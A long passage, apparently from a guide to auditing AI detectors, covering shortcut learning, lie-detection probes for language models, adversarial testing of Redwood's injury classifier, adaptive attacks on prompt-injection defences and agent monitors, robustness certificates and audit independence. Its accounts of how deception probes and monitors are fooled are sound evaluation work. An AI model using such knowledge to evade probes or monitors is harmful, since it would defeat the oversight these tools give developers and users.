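Next, the researchers trained a generative network to turn negative images into convincing positive ones, and the reverse. It changed the opacity of the lungs, as a radiologist would expect, but it also added and removed markers and altered the image borders. The detectors assigned most of the altered images to the new class. This shows that some of the changes affected the detectors' output, but not which ones.

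To find that out, they edited the images by hand, swapping the markers between a positive and a negative image. As a control, they also swapped 1,000 random patches of the same size.

| Edit | Change in log odds of COVID-19 | Random patches with a larger effect |
|---|---|---|
| Positive image gets the marker from a negative one | −5.63 | 0 of 1,000 |
| Negative image gets the marker from a positive one | +13.85 | 4 of 1,000 |
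| Shoulders in a negative image moved to the top corners | +6.57 | 4 of 1,000 |

A change of 13.85 in log odds multiplies the odds by about a million. A marker has no medical connection to the disease, so these edits show that the detectors used a shortcut. But these figures come from editing individual images, so they don't show how much of the detectors' overall accuracy depended on markers.

Testing at other hospitals would not have exposed every shortcut. The researchers found that networks could also recognise a patient's sex and the direction of the X-ray beam at new hospitals, and that differences in patient positioning were similar in both datasets. A detector that uses such cues keeps some of its accuracy at a new hospital. The researchers concluded that only a minority of their detectors' performance came from signs of disease. DeGrave thought the published detectors were rarely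 or never used clinically, although at least one, COVID-Net, had reached several hospitals for purposes that remain unclear.

Later studies suggest that the problem depends heavily on how people assemble the data. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* (2023) describes classifiers that each recognise one cue, such as the sharpness of an image. If such a classifier can tell the positive images in a dataset from the negative ones, the cue is available as a shortcut. Sharpness and contrast were both available as shortcuts in COVIDx, a public dataset assembled by computer scientists, but neither was in three datasets curated by medical professionals. The method examines the data, not a detector, so it shows only which shortcuts a detector could have learned.

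Cues that come from the patients are harder to remove by collecting data carefully. Yuzhe Yang and colleagues reported in 2024 that detectors of several diseases in medical images used demographic information as a shortcut. Correcting for this worked on data like the training data, but often not at new hospitals.

### Explanations suggest cues and interventions test them

A saliency map shows which part of an image affects the score, but not which feature of that part matters. When a map highlights the lungs, the detector may be responding to disease or to the image's sharpness, since both are present in the same pixels. A map that highlights the expected region is therefore weak evidence that the detector tracks the property. If the map highlights an unexpected region, the auditor needs a follow-up test, such as the marker swap.

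In feature ablation, the auditor changes the detector instead of the case, removing one of its inputs or internal features and measuring how its performance changes. A large drop shows that the detector was using the feature, provided that removing random features causes a smaller drop. If performance doesn't drop, the detector may still have been using the feature. When two cues always occur together, the detector may rely on both, so it can still use one after the other is removed. This may be why Fomin saw almost no change after deleting 14 features that depended on single datasets.

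Saliency maps and ablation usually require white-box access, which means access to the detector's weights and internal activity. Swapping a marker requires only black-box access, which means the ability to submit images and read the scores. An auditor with only black-box access can therefore test any cue they think of, but has fewer ways to discover which cues to test.

### What probes for lies respond to

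Fomin's detector of malicious prompts was a linear probe, a classifier that takes a weighted sum of a language model's internal activity. In 2025 Nicholas Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues at Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, trained probes to detect deception. They trained one on the same true statements presented twice, once after an instruction to be honest and once after an instruction to be dishonest. The label depended only on the instruction, so the training data did not distinguish deception from being told to deceive.

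They reported AUROCs of at least 0.96 on their test sets. With a threshold meant to give 1% false alarms on ordinary conversations, a probe caught 96% of the deceptive replies in a role-playing test. *Did you lie?*, a paper from the UK AI Security Institute, reports that the released code set this threshold using the scores of individual tokens (short pieces of text), although the probe judges a reply by the average score of its tokens. Setting the threshold on whole replies lowered recall in the paper's replication to 73.2%.

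Kieron Kretschmar and colleagues built LIARS' BENCH in 2025 to test such detectors on different kinds of lie. It contains 72,863 honest and lying replies from four models. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* describes three of its settings, which that study uses to check whether a probe trained on one kind of lie detects others:

- A user states a harmful aim, and the model denies knowing the answer to the user's question.
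- Under the same pressure, the model picks a different answer from the one it normally gives.
- In a game, the model claims the opposite of its established description of itself.

In many of the benchmark's settings, the Apollo probe and an older type of lie detector had a balanced accuracy close to chance (50%). Balanced accuracy is the average of recall and the share of honest replies that the detector leaves unflagged. This suggests that the detectors had learned something narrower than lying, but some of the labels are doubtful. In the second setting, the AI Security Institute researchers had a second model check one model's replies, and the second model disagreed with the reference answer for 34% of the supposed lies and 13% of the honest replies.

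They also compared models told to lie with models trained to lie. The Apollo probe's median balanced accuracy was 0.85 on the first group and 0.52 on the second. Its AUROC fell less, from 0.91 to 0.75, so part of the problem was that the threshold no longer suited the scores. But the two groups also lied about different things. To separate the effect of the training from the effect of what the lies were about, the researchers told a model that hadn't been trained to lie to hide knowledge of the user's gender, as some of the trained models did. The Apollo probe's balanced accuracy was still only 0.50, so it fails on this behaviour even without the training. The researchers' own probe, which reads the model's activity as it answers the follow-up question "did you lie?", scored 0.85 on the instructed version but much worse on the trained one, so the training seems to cause that probe's failure.

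*Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026) reports the most direct tests for shortcuts. Three language models each answered 1,486 yes-or-no questions about facts, once as an ordinary assistant and once as a character with false beliefs, such as a flat-earther or a medieval physician. The probes had to distinguish the true answers from the false ones.

In this first version, every false answer followed a prompt that described a character, so a probe could have succeeded by recognising the prompt. In the second version, the researchers placed both answers after the character prompt. They also built three tests, each of which reverses the usual link between truth and a suspected cue:

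- **Likelihood.** Language models usually find true answers more probable. In the first version of the character test, the true answer was the more probable one in 83% of pairs. In this test, a game that rewards wrong answers makes the false answer more probable.
- **Persona belief.** The prompt says that a character named Nora privately believes that 7 × 6 is 13, and leaves open whether she will say so. The false answer agrees with her belief.
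- **Compliance.** The prompt asks for 7 + 6 in square brackets. The true answer is (13), in the wrong brackets, and the false answer is [11].

These three tests include only the two cells of the crossed design in which cue and truth disagree, so a detector that responds only to the cue would have an AUROC near 0, not 0.5. The table gives results for Meta's Llama 3.3 70B.

| Probe | Characters, separate prompts | Characters, same prompt | Likelihood | Persona belief | Compliance |
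|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo, instructions | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.399 | 0.747 | 0.170 |
| Apollo, role-play | 0.941 | 0.819 | 0.720 | 0.640 | 0.393 |
| "Did you lie?" | 0.901 | 0.328 | 1.000 | 0.993 | 0.141 |
| DolusChat | 0.906 | 0.901 | 0.639 | 1.000 | 0.032 |
| New probe | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

All five probes appear to perform well with separate prompts, but with the same prompt, two of them rank true answers below false ones more often than not. On the compliance test, every earlier probe but one was worse than chance, and the exception gave reversed answers on several other tests. These probes apparently score an answer that breaks an instruction as a lie.

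The character results depend on a disputed definition. Von Klinski and colleagues count a statement as a lie if it contradicts what the model says as an ordinary assistant, even when the model is playing a part, so Smith and colleagues' doubts about role-play apply here. The compliance test avoids that dispute because it involves only a wrong sum. However, the researchers wrote both sums themselves and inserted them as the model's reply, so the test shows how the probes respond to false statements in general, not to lies the model chose to tell.

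The researchers trained the new probe on simple facts, such as which country a city is in, and on questions that came with an instruction to give the wrong answer. The training data included both the true answer and the obedient one, each labelled true or false. This broke the link between truth and compliance, and also the link between truth and likelihood, because the obedient answer was far more probable. The perfect scores on those two tests are therefore unsurprising. The result for characters under the same prompt is better evidence, because the training data contained no characters.

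Adding variety to the training data may be less useful if it leaves such links intact. When the AI Security Institute researchers retrained the Apollo probe on a more varied set of instructions, its median balanced accuracy on prompted lies fell from 0.84 to 0.81. But the two studies used different tests, so the comparison is only suggestive.

### Cues that nobody has named

Crossed designs, pairs and suites all require someone to name the cue first, so they can miss cues nobody has thought of. On Gemma 4, a model from Google, the "did you lie?" probe had a nearly perfect AUROC on all three cue tests, but only 0.171 on the character test with the same prompt. Von Klinski and colleagues infer that there are probably further cues they haven't identified. On Llama, by contrast, the DolusChat probe had the worst compliance result of all and still did well on the character test, so sensitivity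 to compliance doesn't by itself predict failure on that test.

An auditor can instead search for groups of cases with unusually many errors, then look for what the cases in each group have in common. But there are so many possible groups that many will have a high error rate by chance. If a group can require, exclude or ignore each of 20 yes-or-no features, there are 3²⁰, or about 3.5 billion, possible groups. Even if the auditor tested only 1,000 groups with no real excess of errors, a test at the usual 5% significance level would wrongly flag about 50 of them.

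Feng, Gossmann and colleagues (2024), in *Is this Model Reliable for Everyone?*, reduce the problem by asking only whether any bad group exists. Their method applies to detectors whose scores are meant as probabilities, so that among inputs with a score of 0.2, about 20% should have the property. To look for groups in which the property is more common than the scores imply, the auditor proceeds as follows:

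1. Split the labelled cases into two parts.
2. On the first part, train several models to predict the detector's residual, which is the label (1 or 0) minus the score. A high prediction marks a case where the detector is probably underestimating.
3. Sort the cases in the second part from the highest predicted residual to the lowest.
4. Go down the list, multiply each case's actual residual by the predicted one, and keep a running total. If the detector really does underestimate some group, the total climbs while the list passes through that group and then levels off.
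5. Take the highest total that any of the models reaches. Compare it with the totals from many simulated datasets, whose labels are drawn at random using the detector's own scores as the probabilities. If the real total exceeds 95% of the simulated ones, conclude that a bad group exists.

For example, suppose 200 messages in the second part mention a parcel delivery. Their scores average 0.02, which implies four frauds, but 30 of them are frauds. If the first part contained enough similar messages, these 200 would come near the top of the list, and the 26 extra frauds would raise the total. The auditor can also allow a tolerance by adding a small amount to every score before calculating the actual residuals and simulating the labels.

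Because the second part is not used to choose the groups, a well-calibrated detector fails the test at most 5% of the time, however many groups are considered. Trying more models also reduces statistical power only slightly. Feng and colleagues say that methods that identify the groups with a statistical guarantee typically need at least tens of thousands of cases, and that theirs can work with fewer. The position of the peak indicates the size of the bad group. A detector that passes may still have a bad group, since the sample may be too small or the models may not have learned to predict the errors.

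A search can find a shortcut only where the shortcut causes errors. In the fraud example, the link detector always misses the 50 frauds without links. A search could find this group even if nobody had thought of links, as long as the models can use the recorded features to distinguish messages with links from those without. If every fraud in the test had a link and no harmless message did, the link detector would make no errors, so a search could not find the shortcut.

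In the first COVID-19 dataset, the markers and the diagnosis nearly always went together, so searching for errors among its own test images would probably have turned up little. An auditor would have to search images from other hospitals, have a radiologist look for what the misclassified ones share, and then edit that feature to see whether the score changes.

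## How is a detector tested against someone trying to make it fail?

Nearly all the tests described so far use cases chosen before anyone saw the detector's output on them. In an adversarial test, a person or program searches for inputs on which the detector fails, using the detector's output on each attempt to choose the next. An adaptive attack is a search designed specifically for the detector being tested.

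### What to settle before the search starts

The result of a search for failures depends on who searches and what they have to work with, so the auditor has to set these conditions in advance and report them.

Searchers with black-box access may see only whether the detector flagged an input, or they may also see its score. The score helps a great deal, because a change that lowers it from 0.9 to 0.6 shows the searcher which direction to continue in, even if the input is still flagged. With white-box access, searchers can also calculate which parts of the input matter most. Searchers should know how the detector works and have at least as much access as a real attacker would. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026), a study of defences for chatbots, reports only results from attackers who know the defence they face. It discloses that the researchers lacked the resources for an adaptive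 attack on one of the defences, and it does not present that defence as having survived one.

The auditor also has to define a valid failure. A valid miss is an input that has the property but scores below the threshold the detector will use. Much academic research allows searchers to make only small changes to a given input, on the assumption that these leave the right answer unchanged. Other tests allow any input, so someone has to check the right answer for each one. *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples* (2018) proposed a contest of this kind, in which classifiers tell birds from bicycles in arbitrary images. Several people label each image, and the organisers exclude it unless all agree that it is obviously a bird or obviously a bicycle.

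Someone other than the searcher should confirm each failure, because searchers want their attempts to count. It also helps if the people confirming don't know which cases came from the search. Even then, confirmation is difficult, because a search tends to produce borderline cases. In the injury-detector project, the two people labelling each text disagreed on 0.4% of ordinary texts and 10.2% of those from the search. A program can't easily do this job because, as Ziegler points out in the AXRP interview, a model that could reliably tell whether an altered text still describes an injury would have made a better detector.

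The simplest stopping rule is a fixed number of hours. Dividing the number of confirmed failures by the hours worked then gives a fair estimate of how quickly these searchers find failures. If the search stops at the first failure instead, a lucky find after five minutes would give a misleading estimate of twelve per hour.

Testers may take days to find the first failure, then use the same tactic to find twenty more in an hour. An auditor should therefore report both the time to first failure and the number of failures per hour, along with the number of distinct tactics. The severity of the failures also matters, because missing an explicit description of a death is more worrying than missing a vague hint of an injury.

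### The injury detector under attack

The 2022 injury-detector project by Ziegler and colleagues is still a useful example because they ran a large random test and an adversarial test on the same detectors. They hoped to train a detector that would never miss an injury. They counted any harm at least as bad as a bruise or a cut, including illness and death, if the last sentence of a four-sentence story excerpt introduced it or revealed that it was worse than it had seemed.

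They trained four versions, each on 166,210 labelled excerpts. The baseline version used only excerpts from fan fiction whose last sentence came from the story-writing model. For the later versions, the researchers replaced some of these excerpts with the results of attacks on earlier versions:

- The second version included 1,492 texts from contractors who were trying to write injuries that the detector would miss.
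- The third also included 12,514 paraphrases of such texts, written by the language model GPT-3.
- The fourth also included 4,904 texts that contractors had rewritten with a tool that highlighted influential words and suggested replacements.

The final adversarial test lasted 14 days. Contractors started from texts that described injuries and rewrote them with the tool until the detector's score fell below the threshold. Each contractor attacked a randomly assigned version of the detector every day without knowing which one. The versions had slightly different thresholds, so the researchers rescaled the scores to make the thresholds look the same. Contractors clocked in and out, and the system clocked them out after five minutes of inactivity. Two other contractors then checked each text, and a third settled any disagreement. The test produced 1,584 texts, 84% of which described an injury.

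The table compares the baseline with the fourth version, with 95% intervals in brackets. The figures without the tool come from a smaller experiment.

| | Baseline | Fourth version |
|---|---|---|
| Injuries missed in the random test | 2 of 2,447 | 2 of 2,447 |
| Miss rate | 0.08% (0.01% to 0.30%) | 0.08% (0.01% to 0.30%) |
| False alarm rate | 25.5% | 24.5% |
| Minutes per failure, with the tool | 13 (12 to 14) | 26 (24 to 29) |
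| Minutes per failure, without the tool | 20 (16 to 24) | 44 (31 to 67) |

The second version missed three injuries and the third missed two, with false alarm rates of 27.0% and 27.8%. The random test therefore didn't distinguish the four versions, but in the adversarial test, contractors using the tool found about 4.6 failures per hour against the baseline and 2.3 against the fourth version.

The random test produced too few misses to be informative. Suppose the attacks had helped halve the miss rate, from 0.08% to 0.04%. To have an 80% chance of detecting this at the usual 5% significance level, the researchers would have needed about 59,000 injuries for each version, or 2.4 million random excerpts. Running both versions on the same excerpts would have reduced this to about 20,000 injuries at best. The adversarial test yielded about 1,330 confirmed failures in two weeks.

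The few misses in the random test were also debatable. All four versions together missed only four different texts, and the researchers considered only one of them clearly injurious. In another, a character tells someone that he didn't look so good last time, which might mean that he was hurt or drunk.

A detector that takes twice as much work to fool doesn't necessarily fail half as often in ordinary use. When the researchers reweighted their labels to simulate the filtered output, an estimated 3.0 injuries per 100,000 accepted sentences got through with the baseline and 2.2 with the fourth version. Both intervals extend down to zero, so the difference is not evidence of an improvement.

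### What training on failures teaches

Contractors may have needed more time because the fourth version had become better at recognising injuries, or because it had learned to recognise the kind of text that these contractors wrote with this tool. Rewriting a sentence word by word often leaves odd phrasing, which the detector could use as a shortcut of the kind that crossed tests are meant to reveal. The final test used the same method as the last round of training, so it can't show which explanation is right. Redwood later said it suspected that much of the measured gain came from such telltale signs.

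The time per failure also roughly doubled without the tool, which is some evidence against this. But the training data also included texts written without the tool, so those attacks weren't a new kind either.

The failures that contractors found in later versions also seemed less severe. One researcher rated the severity of ten texts per version from 1 to 10, without knowing which version each had fooled, and the average was lower for the versions trained on more kinds of attack. The instructions may have limited this comparison. Contractors had to get the score as low as possible while keeping an injury in the text, so they moved towards borderline cases. Because of a misunderstanding with the labelling company, the people checking the texts also couldn't answer "unsure", and many borderline texts counted as failures.

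One of the researchers, however, used the same tool for about an hour and wrote a text in which a character unambiguously dies, and the detector let it through. After the paper came out, the team found another blatant failure in about 40 minutes. The detector gave that text a 0.10% probability of describing an injury, below even its very cautious threshold. Redwood then said that the tone of its original announcement had been too positive and that it regretted giving a misleading impression. The training had not reduced the rate of random failures or eliminated the blatant ones.

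The team gave several reasons for this. The contractors reused a handful of simple tactics and had little reason to try others, because the team retrained the detector only once while collecting the last set of attacks. The detector was also too small to learn much from the failures. At a threshold of 0.5, it still classified more than 99% of the rewritten texts in a validation set as harmless. In the AXRP interview, Ziegler adds that the definition of injury was too broad. He would now use a narrow definition of the failures that matter and train the detector to flag a wider range of cases as a safety margin.

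*Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) reports similar results for a different kind of defence, meant to stop AI agents from obeying instructions hidden in the material they read. It reports that training on attacks leaves a defence brittle if the examples cover too few strategies. Some defences that stopped most attacks in a fixed set let through as many as 50% of adaptive ones. The choice of cases may explain part of that gap, because the fixed test used 420 cases and the adaptive test used 40 that the researchers had selected as vulnerable.

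An auditor can guard against this problem, as against dependence on a data source, by testing with sources that were not used in training. If the makers trained the detector on failures found by one group of people and one tool, the audit should use other people and other tools. A detector that has learned only the style of the earlier attacks will then perform worse.

### Why a failed search proves less than a successful one

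One confirmed failure refutes the claim that a detector has no failures. This result doesn't depend on luck or sample size, and anyone with access to the same version of the detector can check it. But one failure isn't enough to estimate how common such failures are.

A failed search for inputs that fool a detector is much weaker evidence than a successful one. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) points out that when a classifier withstands an attack, usually the most anyone can say is that this particular attack found nothing.

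It is possible to put a number on this if failures turn up at a steady average rate. When a searcher needs m minutes per failure on average, the chance of finding none in t minutes is

P(no failure in t minutes) = e^(−t/m)

For the fourth injury detector, searchers took a mean time m of 26 minutes to find a failure, so about one in ten hour-long searches would have found nothing. By the rule of three, if searchers find no failures in T hours, then with 95% confidence their average rate is below 3/T failures per hour. If they found none in 100 hours, we could say with the same confidence that they need at least 33 hours per failure on average.

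This limit applies only to the same people using the same methods. More hours from the contractors would not have shown how quickly a researcher with different ideas could find a blatant failure. The assumption of a steady rate is also doubtful, since failures come much faster once someone has found a tactic that works. If a developer has planted a secret trigger, a search of any realistic length may miss it.

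Past results are also discouraging. *TriShieldRAG* (2026) describes several examples from research on image classifiers. Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner showed that ten methods for detecting manipulated inputs all failed against attacks designed for each one. With Anish Athalye, they then broke seven of nine defences accepted at one conference, and a later study of thirteen more had the same result. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) found that twelve well-known defences for language models were far weaker against adaptive attacks than against the fixed test sets commonly used to evaluate them.

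A search that finds no failures is more informative if the searchers have shown that they can find them. An auditor can have them attack a second detector with known weaknesses, under the same conditions and without telling them which is which. If they find a failure every 13 minutes in that detector but none in a hundred hours in the other, lack of skill probably doesn't explain the difference, though the searchers might still share a blind spot. Writing down beforehand what each result would mean also helps. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) does this for monitors that check an AI agent's actions, and treats a near-zero success rate as evidence for a monitor only if the attack was strong and optimised against that monitor.

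### Certificates

For some inputs, an auditor can avoid this asymmetry by proving that no failure exists nearby. Such a proof, called a robustness certificate, holds no matter who searches or for how long. Exact methods examine the network itself, and when Cohen and colleagues wrote, none had worked on more than moderately large networks. The most widely used method for large networks is randomized smoothing. Mathias Lecuyer and colleagues proposed it as a provable defence, and Cohen and colleagues proved the strongest possible guarantee for it with normally distributed noise.

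Smoothing turns an existing detector into a new one. To classify an image, the new detector makes many copies of it and adds random noise to every number in each copy, drawn from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. It runs the original detector on all the copies and returns the majority answer. If p is the probability that a noisy copy gets that answer, the certified radius is

R = σ × Φ⁻¹(p)

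Φ⁻¹(p) is the point on a standard normal distribution with a share p of the distribution below it. It is 0 for p = 0.5 and 2.33 for p = 0.99. With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.99, the radius is 0.5 × 2.33, or about 1.16. The smoothed detector then gives the same answer for every image less than 1.16 away from the original, where distance is the square root of the sum of the squared changes.

The proof considers the worst possible case. Suppose an attacker changes the image by an amount d. This shifts the whole cloud of noisy copies by d, but if d is small compared with σ, the old and new clouds largely overlap, so the detector's answers can't change much overall. The attacker gains most if the copies with the other answer all lie in the direction of the shift, behind a flat boundary. Even then, the share of copies with the original answer falls only to

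Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − d/σ)

If d is less than σ × Φ⁻¹(p), this stays above one half, so the majority doesn't change. The argument holds regardless of how the original detector works.

Nobody can calculate p exactly for a neural network, so the auditor estimates it from a sample of noisy copies and uses the lower limit of an exact binomial confidence interval. If 9,900 of 10,000 copies get the same answer, the auditor can be 99.9% confident that p is at least 0.9865, which reduces the radius from 1.16 to about 1.11. If all 10,000 agree, the radius is still only about 3.2σ.

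When the vote is close, the procedure abstains. In one of Cohen and colleagues' tests, it abstained on 12% of images when it used 100 copies of each and 1% when it used 10,000. An attacker can cause an abstention by altering an image until the vote is nearly even, so an auditor has to decide in advance whether an abstention counts as a flag.

Researchers usually report certified accuracy, the share of test images that the smoothed classifier labels correctly with a radius of at least a given size. The table shows results for ImageNet, with pixel values scaled from 0 to 1. A radius of 1 is enough to change a single value from 0 to 1, or 1,000 values by 8/255 each. The 2019 column gives Cohen and colleagues' results with the best σ for each radius. The other figures come from *Dual Randomized Smoothing* (Sun, Mao and Vechev, 2025), whose own method uses a second network to choose σ for each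 image.

| Radius | 2019, best σ | 2025, σ = 0.5 | 2025, σ = 1.0 | 2025, σ chosen per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | | 74.4% | 56.0% | 74.0% |
| 0.5 | 49% | 64.4% | 47.8% | 60.6% |
| 1.0 | 37% | 52.4% | 37.4% | 48.0% |
| 1.5 | | 34.8% | 29.4% | 33.6% |
| 2.0 | 19% | 0% | 24.0% | 17.0% |

Results have improved considerably since 2019, but certification still lowers accuracy a lot. *Adaptive Diffusion Denoised Smoothing* (2025) reports that the type of classifier used in the 2025 columns is 88.6% accurate without smoothing. With σ = 0.5, accuracy drops to 74.4% before allowing for any attack, and at a radius of 1 the guarantee covers only about half of the images. More noise makes larger radii possible but hides more of the image. The zero in the table comes from the 3.2σ limit on the radius, which is 1.6 for σ = 0.5.

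ImageNet has 1,000 classes, so a detector that makes a single yes-or-no decision may do better. *Traffic-Aware Randomized Smoothing for LLM-Based Network Intrusion Detection* (2026) applies the method to detectors of attacks on computer networks. In every comparison, the share of actual attacks that the smoothed detectors withstood was higher than their certified accuracy, by up to 30 percentage points. Some of that gap exists only because the attack test left out inputs that the detector already got wrong. The attacks were also fixed in advance, using a different model, and an adaptive attacker would probably have done better.

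Certification is slow because the network must be run on thousands of noisy copies of each input. *RRISE* (2026) puts the time to certify 50,000 ImageNet images by the 2019 method at over 1,500 hours on a graphics processor, and proposes training another network to predict the results. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) reports that certification is nearly ten times faster when a simpler approximation replaces the network around each input.

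### Why a certificate doesn't cover every input with the property

The guarantee applies to the smoothed detector. An auditor who smooths a finished detector has certified a different one, with its own miss rate and false alarm rate. The result is useful only if the makers deploy the smoothed version.

The certificate also guarantees only that the answer stays the same, not that it is right. If the smoothed detector misses a case, a certificate for that case guarantees that it also misses every nearby case. Among inputs that have the property, an auditor interested in misses should therefore count those that the detector both flags and certifies.

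The certified region is small in everyday terms. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels contains 150,528 numbers. Raising each one by 1% of the full range brightens the image so slightly that a person would hardly notice, but it moves the image a distance of 3.9, well beyond every radius in the table. A smoothed detector may well give the right answer for the brighter image, but the certificate doesn't guarantee it.

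Text needs a different kind of noise, because you can't add a small number to a word. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (2026) describes a method in which the smoothed detector randomly deletes words or parts of words from each copy and takes a vote. *AdaptDel* (2025) uses random deletion to certify that the answer stays the same for every text within a given number of insertions, deletions and substitutions of the original. A paraphrase can easily exceed that number of edits while describing the same injury.

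Small edits can also change the right answer. "He was not hurt" and "He was hurt" differ by one word. If a certificate guarantees that a detector's answer stays the same after any one-word edit to either sentence, the detector must get one of them wrong. A certificate for text can therefore guarantee a mistake on the kind of change that minimal pairs test. The problem is less serious for images, since small changes to a few pixel values rarely change what a picture shows.

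The biggest limitation is that each certificate covers only inputs within a few edits of a particular one. An auditor can certify 3,000 known injury descriptions, but the remark about a character's only remaining hand may not be within a few edits of any of them. To guarantee that the detector flags every injury, the auditor would need certified regions covering every possible description of an injury, and nobody can list all those descriptions.

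The auditor can extend the claim somewhat by testing a random sample. Suppose the auditor draws inputs with the property at random from the population, and the smoothed detector flags and certifies 90% of them. Then an attacker who starts from a random input with the property and stays within the radius can succeed on at most about 10% of such inputs, apart from sampling error. This guarantee is useful against someone who has to start from an existing image and can alter it only slightly. The contractors who attacked the injury detector could rewrite as much of a text as they liked, and for attackers with that freedom the auditor still has to rely on a search.

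## What makes an audit independent, and can a developer defeat it?

The tests described so far depend on the auditor testing the same detector that users will get, without interference from the developer. But the developer has a financial interest in the result and usually controls access to the detector. An audit involves several decisions, and a reader can ask who made each one.

### Who makes the decisions

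| Decision | What a developer who controls it could do | What a reader can check |
|---|---|---|
| Who pays | Hire a lenient auditor and drop a strict one | The length of the contract, and any other business between the two |
| Who defines the property | Leave out the kinds of case that the detector misses | Whether the auditor wrote the definition before testing |
| Who supplies and labels the cases | Pick easy cases, or train on them | Where the cases came from and who had seen them |
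| Who sets the threshold | Pick the most flattering one afterwards | Whether customers use the same threshold |
| Who runs the detector | Answer the test with a different model | Whose computers ran it, and which version |
| Who may publish | Commission several audits and release the best | Whether the auditor needed permission |

Cen and Alur's *AI Auditing and the Access Question* distinguishes internal auditors, who are employees of the organisation being audited, from external auditors, who are its contractors, and third-party auditors, who are neither. An external auditor may want to be hired again, and some laws try to limit this pressure. Under the EU's Digital Services Act, an auditor may not audit the same online service for more than ten years in a row, or sell its provider other services in the year before or after an audit. New York City requires annual audits of automated hiring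 tools and makes employers publish a summary.

These rules cover payment and publication, but control over the test cases can matter more. A developer who only pays the auditor can at most hope for leniency, but supplying the cases can let a developer largely determine the measured miss rate, even without paying. An audit can also be partly independent. Tuzhykov tested Tuteliq Detect with his own cases but used the company's evaluation software.

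### A government test on images that developers never see

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) makes most of these decisions itself when it tests face-analysis software. *Face Analysis Technology Evaluation (FATE) Part 10* (Ngan, Grother and Hom, 2023) tested detectors of presentation attacks, in which someone tries to fool a face-recognition camera. The attacker may hold up a printed photo, replay a video on a screen or wear a mask. Some attackers want to impersonate another person, for example to get into a bank account, and others want to avoid being recognized, for example when entering a casino.

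Forty-five developers submitted 82 prototype algorithms. NIST ran them offline on archived images that it had kept from the developers, so they couldn't use the images to train or adjust their software. A press release on GuruFocus from Aware, one of the developers, quotes further details from the NIST report. The test set contained about 20,000 attack attempts of nine kinds and 21,000 genuine presentations. All 82 algorithms attempted to detect impersonation, and 27 also attempted to detect evasion.

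The attack methods were all public knowledge, so developers could have prepared for them, but according to Aware, NIST did not disclose every method it used. This is a sensible compromise because it keeps developers from training only for the test, while leaving them no fair complaint that an attack was unheard of.

Several developers' algorithms detected printed photos, replayed videos, protective face masks and flexible silicone masks well, but some other attacks produced high error rates in every algorithm. Biometric Update's *ID R&D claims leadership among ‘extremely accurate’ leaders in NIST PAD test* reports that one company's miss rate on printed photos and replays was close to zero. Biometric Update's *Biometric presentation attack detection shows maturity in NIST evaluation* reports that combining several algorithms improved results.

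Even a test of this size has limited precision for each kind of attack, because 20,000 attempts of nine kinds average about 2,200 per kind. If an algorithm caught all of 2,200 independent attacks, its miss rate would be below 0.14% with 95% confidence, by the rule of three. Several images of the same mask aren't independent, so the real limit would be higher.

NIST can also prevent developers from choosing a threshold that makes their detectors look better. Its *FATE MORPH*, a continuing test of software that detects morphs (images that blend two people's faces), compares algorithms at a fixed false alarm rate of 0.3% and reports how many morphs each one misses. Customers still have to check the threshold on their own photos, where it may produce a different false alarm rate.

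Repeated submissions could let developers tune their software to the hidden images. NIST limits this in the morph test and several other face tests by accepting at most one submission from each developer every four months (NIST 2016). The tests are free to developers (Hanaoka 2025, *FATE*), so NIST doesn't depend on their fees.

The developer still chooses which software to submit. NIST's results are evidence about a commercial product only if the developer sells the version NIST tested, and this test covered prototypes. It also excluded systems that use 3D or infrared cameras or that ask the user to respond to a challenge.

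### What each level of access allows

NIST runs the software on its own computers but treats it as a black box. Who runs the detector is therefore a separate question from how much the auditor can see. More access lets an auditor draw more conclusions.

| Access | What the auditor can do | What this can establish |
|---|---|---|
| Flags | Submit inputs and count mistakes | Error rates at the current threshold, and whether a cue changes the flag |
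| Scores | Compare thresholds and measure small changes | AUROC, and how strongly a cue affects the score |
| Explanations | See what the explanation method gives as the reason for an answer | Which cues to test and, for some simple models, whether a feature matters at all |
| Weights | Run the detector privately, calculate which parts of an input matter and remove internal features | Which version the audit covers, and how the detector holds up against a stronger search |
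| Training data | Look for copied test cases and for cues that accompany the property | Whether the detector could have memorised the test, and which shortcuts were available |

Cen and Alur ask how little access an audit needs. Companies want to protect trade secrets, and some laws let them. California's privacy law, for example, does not require a business to reveal trade secrets in its risk assessments. Auditors also have limited time and money. Black-box tests are cheap to repeat and don't need rewriting when the developer changes the model or its training. Cen and Alur add that auditors could not design a separate procedure for every company's training process, so full access to that process is often unnecessary.

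Stephen Casper and colleagues argued in 2024 that black-box access is insufficient for a rigorous audit. Cen and Alur summarise their reasons:

- It is hard to understand a system's overall behaviour from individual queries.
- The auditor can't study its components separately.
- Simple tests can give misleading results.
- Methods for explaining a model from its outputs alone are limited.
- The auditor can't suggest how to fix a model that fails.

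Cen and Alur agree that broader access is valuable, and they note that black-box tests reveal nothing about a developer's intentions or working practices.

Whether black-box access is enough to audit a detector depends on the claim the auditor wants to support. For an error-rate claim, the auditor needs only the detector's flags, labelled cases and assurance that the flags come from the right model. An auditor can report that a detector misses 5% of frauds without knowing how to repair it. Black-box access is a greater handicap for a property claim or a search claim, because it makes shortcuts and failures harder to find.

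### When one explanation replaces thousands of queries

Suppose an auditor suspects that a lung-cancer detector responds to pen markings on X-rays. *XAudit* (Yadav, Moshkovitz and Chaudhuri, 2022) counts a feature as *sensitive* if changing it alone ever changes the detector's answer. Without explanations of the detector's answers, the auditor can query random pairs of inputs that differ only in that feature. If the feature changes the answer in at least 0.1% of pairs, the auditor needs about 3,000 pairs, or 6,000 queries, to be 95% sure of detecting this.

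With the right explanation, one query is enough if the detector is a linear classifier, which flags an input when a weighted sum of its features exceeds a threshold. The explanation is a *counterfactual*, the closest input that gets the other answer. For example, suppose a fraud detector flags a message when

2 × link score + 1 × urgency score > 3

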